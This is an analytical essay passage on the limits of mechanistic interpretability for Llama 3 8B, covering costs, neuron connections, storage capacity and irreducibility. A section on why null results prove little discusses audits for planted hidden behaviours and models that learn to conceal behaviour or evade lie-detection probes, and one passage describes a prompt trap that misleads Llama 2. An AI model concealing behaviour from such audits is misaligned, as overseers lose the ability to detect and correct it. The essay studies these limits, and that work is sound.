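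Anthropic moved closer to the pragmatic side during 2026. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for something like an MRI scan for AI and set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. That goal was already practical, but he hoped to reach it largely by mapping features and circuits. The interpretability team went further in 2026 by turning towards near-term safety work, and natural language autoencoders fit that work well.

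Cammarata's October essay on neurons was more optimistic. If most neurons have one main job, researchers can study them directly without first training a dictionary, and explaining a whole network looks less hopeless. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises the argument this way but calls its most optimistic version highly speculative. Nanda, the best-known pragmatist, seems unconvinced, judging by his lukewarm reaction.

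Shone and Dunlap's work is useful to both sides because it supports the idea that a network's own neurons are readable and tests those neurons against simple alternatives on practical tasks. For everyday uses of a model like Llama 3 8B, the pragmatic side currently has the better evidence, because every successful application so far has relied on partial understanding. The case for seeking fuller understanding depends mainly on whether people need to rule things out.

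### Why finding nothing proves little

One good experiment can show that a mechanism is present. If suppressing the "Texas" neurons makes the model name another state's capital, those neurons affect the answer, whatever the rest of the network does. To show that a mechanism is absent, researchers have to know that they would have found it, even in the parts of the network they haven't explained.

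Even a labeled part of a model can do things its label doesn't describe. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between researchers, one participant questions whether a neuron that activates on French text is a "French neuron". It might do something nobody understands, but only when the text is in French. A model can have many such neurons, and they presumably don't all do the same thing. The useful information would then be in how each neuron's behavior differs from what the label predicts.

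A high score for the explanation as a whole doesn't solve this. Suppose a model's loss is 10 when researchers ablate everything useful and 2 when it runs normally, and a much smaller, harmless model has a loss of 2.8. The small model achieves 90% of the improvement. An explanation that accounts for 90% of the large model's performance might then cover only grammar and common phrases, which the small model also handles. Whatever makes the large model dangerous could be in the remaining 10%. One participant roughly estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would correspond to a model no better than GPT-3.5.

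A more optimistic participant replies that explanations can be useful without being nearly complete. Some of the missing performance may also come from ablation, which puts a network into states it never normally reaches. But the participant is pessimistic about ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features, and thinks this would take an explanation that is about 99.9% complete. By comparison, the dialogue's best example of an explained component is one attention head in GPT-2 Small that stops the model from repeating certain words. The explanation accounts for 77% of what the head contributes on ordinary text, and a more specific version accounts for only 30% to 40%.

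Lists of features are also far from complete. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If that is right, the list covers about 3% at most. Failing to find a feature for deception in such a list would be very weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

A tool that reads out a particular kind of knowledge has a different weakness, which is that finding nothing doesn't prove the knowledge is gone. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* notes that its method detects nothing whether a model has lost a fact or never knew it. That result is reasonable evidence that the knowledge is gone if the model hasn't learned to evade the method, but little evidence if it has. Similarly, the knowledge may be gone from the nine unlearned models that did not rank most of the right answers first, or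 it may be hidden in a way that this test doesn't reveal.

Partial understanding can still lower the estimated chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. Suppose 10% of models have one, and an audit finds it 75% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden behaviour, and 25 of those pass the audit along with all 900 models without one. A model that passes then has a 25 in 925 chance of having a hidden behaviour, or about 2.7%, down from 10%. If the auditor could use only outputs and found hidden behaviours 40% of the time, the chance would be about 6%.

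The weak point in this calculation is the 75%, which comes from behaviours that researchers planted. Nobody knows how often audits catch behaviours that arise by accident in ordinary training or that a model has learned to conceal. If an audit caught only 20% of them, passing it would lower the chance that the model has one from 10% to 8%.

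## Limits: computing, labour and the length of a full explanation

Some obstacles to a full account of Llama 3 8B are matters of expense. Others would remain even if computing and labour were free.

### Computing and storage

Training one dictionary for a small model takes little computing. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports training one for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct in 7.9 hours on a single A800 chip, using about 100 million tokens. The computing required grows with the size of the model, the amount of text and the number of layers that get their own dictionary.

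For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2's 2- and 9-billion-parameter models and for a few layers of a third. Training a dictionary with 131,072 entries on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens, so 8 billion tokens would take about a day. But the collection has more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. Training them all used over 20% as much computing as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. That is roughly 9% of the computing used to train Llama 3 8B, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

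The researchers also saved about 22,500 terabytes of activations and reused them for many dictionaries. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one position in one layer of Gemma 2 9B took up roughly 110 terabytes. The researchers calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than computing them again. Google DeepMind's later collection for the Gemma 3 models, Gemma Scope 2 (2025), needed about 110,000 terabytes, about five times as much as the earlier collection.

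Llama Scope used two bytes per number, while Gemma Scope used four. Its 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B still contain about 172 billion weights, 21 times as many as the model.

Cross-layer transcoders cost more per entry, because each entry has a separate output direction for every later layer. In its 2025 paper on circuit tracing, Anthropic estimated the cost for two Gemma 2 models:

| Model | Entries | Training tokens | Time on one H100 chip |
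|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 hours |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 hours |

The larger run has 2.5 times as many entries and three times as many tokens, which together increase the computing 7.5-fold. The rest of the 18-fold difference arises because the larger model has more layers and they are wider. Llama 3 8B has wider layers than Gemma 2 9B but fewer of them, so a transcoder of the same size would need about as much computing. That is 0.3% of the 1.3 million chip-hours that Meta used to train the model, or about $11,500 at $3 an hour.

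A full record of neuron activity would be much larger. Llama 3 8B has 458,752 neurons, so storing their activations at two bytes each would take about 0.9 MB per token. A billion tokens would take about 900 terabytes, and the 15 trillion tokens in Meta's training text would take almost 14 million terabytes. Researchers seldom need such a record. For example, Choi and colleagues searched a collection that included 10 billion tokens of web text and kept the excerpts that most strongly activated each neuron pole.

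A large company can afford all of this except that last figure, and a university group can afford some of it. The money buys an approximation. Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million entries and was trained on about 16 billion tokens, but its normalised reconstruction error was still 21.7%.

### Who writes the descriptions, and who checks them

The neurons of Llama 3 8B have 917,504 poles. If a person spent five minutes on each, the work would take about 76,000 hours, or 38 years at 2,000 hours a year. At $50 an hour, it would cost $3.8 million.

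Choi and colleagues paid about $21,000 for their automatic catalogue of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or 2.3 cents per pole. The explainer processed 51 billion tokens and generated 595 million, and scoring the results took 2,891 GPU-hours. Spending more on the same method would have helped only a little, because the average score rises quickly over the first few candidate descriptions and slowly after that.

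Writing a first description of every neuron is therefore no longer a serious limit, but reading all the descriptions still takes a long time. The explainer produces about 26 tokens per candidate, so the chosen descriptions total roughly 24 million tokens, or 18 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 1,200 hours to read them once. Choi and colleagues note that even readable descriptions need further sorting before people can use them, and that their tool for grouping neurons sometimes fails to produce informative groups.

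In 2026, Tigges and colleagues used research agents that ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B before describing them. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several agents to propose explanations, split a neuron's behaviour into separate meanings and revise the text when it doesn't match the recorded activations. Cammarata expects researchers to use agents in this way to test explanations of whole circuits. Even at a dollar each, running an agent on every pole of Llama 3 8B would cost under a million dollars.

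The checking is mostly automatic too. The detection test of Tigges and colleagues scores the judge model's answers against the network's own recorded activations. This is an advantage over most work that AI systems do for people, because a persuasive but wrong answer still won't match the recording. But somebody still has to choose the passages, set the threshold below which an activation doesn't count, and notice when a description predicts well for a reason that no reader would guess from its wording.

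People are not a very reliable standard either. When Anthropic's researchers labelled the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition, they made many mistakes by looking only at text excerpts. For example, they thought one feature was for any sum ending in 5, when it was only for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could find the error because they could run all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can list all the requests that a model might refuse, so similar mistakes about refusal features would be much harder to find.

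A person can still audit a sample. If 10% of the descriptions in a catalogue were wrong, someone who checked about 900 at random would usually estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, after 75 hours of work. The time needed does not grow with the size of the catalogue. However, the person would not find the errors outside the sample. Even at an error rate of 1%, about 9,000 descriptions would be wrong, and an engineer relying on a particular description would not know whether it was one of them.

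### A hundred billion pairs

Even an error-free catalogue would leave out the connections between neurons. Llama 3 8B has about 102 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, and each pair has two connection strengths. Ignoring the effect of rescaling, these are calculated by multiplying the earlier neuron's output direction, d, by each of the later neuron's input lists, g and u.

A modern chip could calculate all of these strengths in seconds, but a person who looked at each pair for one second would need more than 3,000 years. Attention adds many more connections, because a neuron can influence a neuron at a later token through any head between them. About 36 trillion of these routes pass through exactly one head.

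Most of these connections probably don't matter, but their size alone doesn't show which ones do, as with the interference weights in the one-layer model. Anthropic examined a feature that makes an 18-layer research model more likely to name a game. Many of its strongest connections led to features with no clear relation to games. Even a large connection between two features has no effect on the model's behaviour if the features are never active together.

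Anthropic therefore weighted each connection by how often its two ends are active together:

score = connection strength × average of (source × target) / average of target

where "source" and "target" are the activations of the two features. Suppose that a target is active with strength 1 on 1,000 tokens, and that a source with a connection of 3 is active with strength 2 on 500 of those tokens. The score is 3 × 1,000 / 1,000 = 3. A source with a connection of 10 that is never active at the same time scores zero. With this ranking, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense.

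The filter has two known faults. It gives some extremely weak connections high scores because the features they link are so often active together, so the ranking can reflect what occurs together in text more than what the network does. It also misses inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together and their connection scores zero, even though that connection may be the reason for the model's answer.

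In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people suppress features for being unable to answer a question. To find the suppressed features, the researchers compared a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". This method works when someone already suspects what to compare.

The filter would be harder to apply to Llama 3 8B's own neurons. Unlike dictionary entries, which are exactly zero on most tokens, gated neurons are almost never exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold below which they treat a neuron as inactive. If Llama needed 37% of its neurons per token, the share suggested by inneratom-ai's count for Granite 8B, about 14 billion pairs would have both neurons active on a single token.

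Focusing on one subject leaves fewer features and connections to study. Anthropic found 2,931 features in its 18-layer model that were active on at least ten of 10,000 addition problems. Most of the connections between them could be interpreted, such as a feature for "6 + 9" promoting numbers that end in 5. For a single prompt, researchers can narrow the analysis further by keeping only the nodes and connections that most influence the answer. Anthropic's usual settings remove about nine in ten nodes and 499 in 500 connections.

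Each cut leaves out part of the explanation. For one prompt about an acronym, Anthropic measured how much of the input to the graph's important nodes came from features that were still in the graph:

| Nodes kept | Input accounted for |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

The best evidence that most pairs can be ignored in Llama 3.1 8B comes from Arora and colleagues, who found small circuits of neurons that reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Even for this task, an account of the connections had to include about 100,000 of them. The evidence covers only the sentences they tested, and a pair that has no effect when the model chooses a verb may be essential when it writes code.

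Rare combinations are even harder to rule out. If two neurons are each active on one token in 10,000, and their activity is unrelated, they are active together about once in 100 million tokens. A search through a billion tokens would find about ten examples, which may be too few to show what the pair does. Three such neurons would be active together about once in a trillion tokens.

Predictions about interactions also get worse as the layers get further apart. Anthropic's researchers made the same change in a model and in the simplified copy they use to draw graphs. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences grew considerably from layer to layer. An account of Llama 3 8B that was fairly accurate for each pair of neighbouring layers could therefore still be wrong about the effect of layer 3 on layer 30.

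### How much information the weights hold

A full description can't be shorter than the information it has to convey. Two studies suggest how much a model of this size can store.

In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained language models on biographies of invented people. A program picked each person's birth date, university, employer and other details at random, so the researchers knew how much information the text contained. Suppose a person works for one of 256 equally likely companies, so that identifying the company takes 8 bits. If the trained model gives the right one a probability of 50%, only 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the model has stored 7 bits. Adding up the bits stored across all the details, Allen-Zhu and Li found that the models could hold about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about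 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

John Morris and colleagues, in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), trained small transformers on random token sequences, which have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. As they added more data, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the bits per weight raised this limit only slightly, which suggests that most of the bits in a weight carry no memorised information.

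For Llama 3 8B's 8.03 billion parameters, these rates come to 2 GB and 3.6 GB. The weights take up 16 GB.

If a model has memorised a million random telephone numbers, any description that predicts how it completes them has to contain the numbers in some form, which limits how short a full explanation can be.

English text carries roughly one bit of information per character, by Claude Shannon's estimate, so 2 GB of information written as prose would fill about 27,000 books of 600,000 characters each, and 3.6 GB would fill about 48,000. Reading them would take between 90 and 160 working years. Existing descriptions are much shorter. The Transluce catalogue, for example, has 24 million tokens, or about 95 MB of plain text, which is less than 5% of 2 GB even if every character carried a full byte of information.

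These figures are limits on what a model can store, and nobody has measured how much Llama 3 8B stores. Both studies used artificial data and mostly much smaller models. Many facts in Meta's training text appear far fewer than 1,000 times, so the model may hold less than 2 bits per parameter. The argument sets a minimum length for a description only if the model is close to its storage limit. That it is close seems plausible, since its 15 trillion tokens of training text contain far more information than the weights could hold.

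The model also can't be mainly a copy of its training text, because 3.6 GB divided by 15 trillion tokens is about 0.002 bits per token. To predict ordinary text as well as it does, the model has to rely heavily on patterns that apply to many sentences.

This supports an optimistic reply to the argument from length. Perhaps a short description could cover the general machinery, including how the model parses a question, looks up a fact and forms a sentence, and a table could list the facts. People understand a telephone directory without reading every entry. A lookup table is also acceptable under ARC's surprise accounting where nothing shorter exists. An engineer could search the table for what the model has stored about Texas and ignore the other entries.

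The reply is persuasive for capitals and telephone numbers, but it is less clear what else belongs in the table. Llama 3 8B adds numbers with the help of thousands of neurons that each follow a small rule. Together these rules are more orderly than a list of facts but too irregular to be a short algorithm. Idioms, spelling and the conventions of different programming languages may be similar. If most of the 2 GB consists of such half-regular patterns, the description of the machinery would not be short. Nobody has measured how much of it does. The model also doesn't store its facts separately, so someone would first have to extract the table from neurons that have other functions too.

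Features for rarer facts are harder to extract. *The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?* (Chris Olah, 2024) describes a dictionary of 13 million features, extracted from Claude, that had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. Claude also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city, which had no entries. Olah assumed at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which would imply at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer in the dictionary's training text. He warned that features rarer than some threshold may be practically impossible to find without a much more efficient method. A large share of the table might then be missing, without any indication of which parts.

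The estimate assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature. If facts are instead spread over neurons for related concepts, as Shone and Dunlap found, a model could represent a coffee shop as a combination of "San Francisco", "café" and part of a name, and would need far fewer features. A full description would still have to include the information in that combination.

### Behaviour that may have no short explanation

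Memorised digits have no short explanation because they are random. One group of researchers suggested that some ordinary skills might not have one either, after trying to explain how the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 (2023) obey an instruction not to say a certain word.

The prompt told the model to answer truthfully in one word but never to say "California", and then asked which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in. Compared with forbidding an incorrect answer, forbidding the correct one lowered the odds of the model giving the correct answer by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. A 1,000-fold drop in odds would reduce a probability of 99% to about 9%.

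The seven-billion-parameter model has 1,057 components that write to the residual stream: the initial embedding, 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs. The researchers replaced their outputs with those from other prompts and found that 35 components accounted for the effect. Seven were MLPs, which the researchers set aside because there was little earlier work on how to analyse them. The other 28 were heads, which differed in where they attended and what they wrote.

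Even the most important heads followed unreliable rules. Some of them lowered the score of whatever they attended to, and they sometimes attended to the wrong word. The researchers exploited this by changing the forbidden word to "floor", which had nothing to do with the question, and describing the assistant as being "from California". The model then answered "Bay" instead of "California".

They conjectured that the suppression might be computationally irreducible, Stephen Wolfram's term for a process whose result nobody can predict without running the whole process. Their evidence for this is weak.

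The trap shows that "the model suppresses the forbidden word" is inaccurate, but not that every accurate description must be as long as the model. A somewhat longer description, which says that certain heads also suppress other words they mistakenly attend to, covers the new case. The trap is also a small success for interpretability, because the researchers found a new failure by studying the heads, a shortcut that would not have existed if the behaviour were irreducible in every respect.

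The search was also limited because it treated each head and each MLP as a single unit and left a fifth of the relevant components unexamined. Later researchers have split heads into smaller parts and traced circuits through individual neurons. Nobody appears to have tried these methods on this task, so it is unknown whether they would find something simpler. The task may also be a poor test. A reader of the study pointed out that people rarely forbid a model to say "California", so the mechanism may have developed for some other purpose and work badly here.

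The researchers found no similar trap for the 70-billion-parameter version and suggest that larger models may use cleaner circuits. But they made no concerted effort to look for one, and the larger model had almost as many relevant components (34). The traps were fragile, and the same prompt could give different results on different computers.

A more general reason to doubt that Wolfram's idea applies directly is that his examples are processes that run for an unlimited number of steps, while Llama 3 8B produces each token in 32 layers. A fixed number of steps still doesn't guarantee a short description. With eight true-or-false inputs, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible rules for choosing a true-or-false output. Fewer than 2²⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 200 bits, so nearly all the rules need at least 200 bits, compared with 256 bits to list every output. But training doesn't pick rules at random,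 and a rule that works on new text usually has some pattern that makes it work.

Researchers also cannot prove that a behaviour has no short explanation by searching for one and failing. No general procedure can determine the length of a behaviour's shortest description, called its Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a short explanation would refute a claim of irreducibility, but if researchers find none after ten years, one may not exist or they may have looked in the wrong way.

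### What more money and AI labour could change

More money would easily pay for larger dictionaries, several descriptions of every neuron and experiments on each one. AI labour would help most with the connections. An agent could trace a circuit for each of 100,000 tasks, including many that no person would have thought of, and compare the results. This would still not cover every input, because there are about 10⁵¹ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Any claim about all of them has to rest on an argument about the weights.

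Researchers don't yet have a method for making such arguments, and a lack of resources isn't the reason. ARC could more or less fully explain a network with 32 parameters but failed with one that has 432, even though the larger network runs almost instantly on a laptop and a person could read all its weights in an afternoon. Researchers need a new idea, which AI systems that do research may find, but buying more chips for the existing methods would not provide it.

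Money and AI labour cannot shorten the incompressible part of a description or give a person time to read 27,000 books. Anthropic's circuit-tracing paper suggests that in the future it may be enough if AI can interpret the features. A program could then hold the whole description of Llama 3 8B and answer questions about it. Users would have to trust the answers or test each one against the model.
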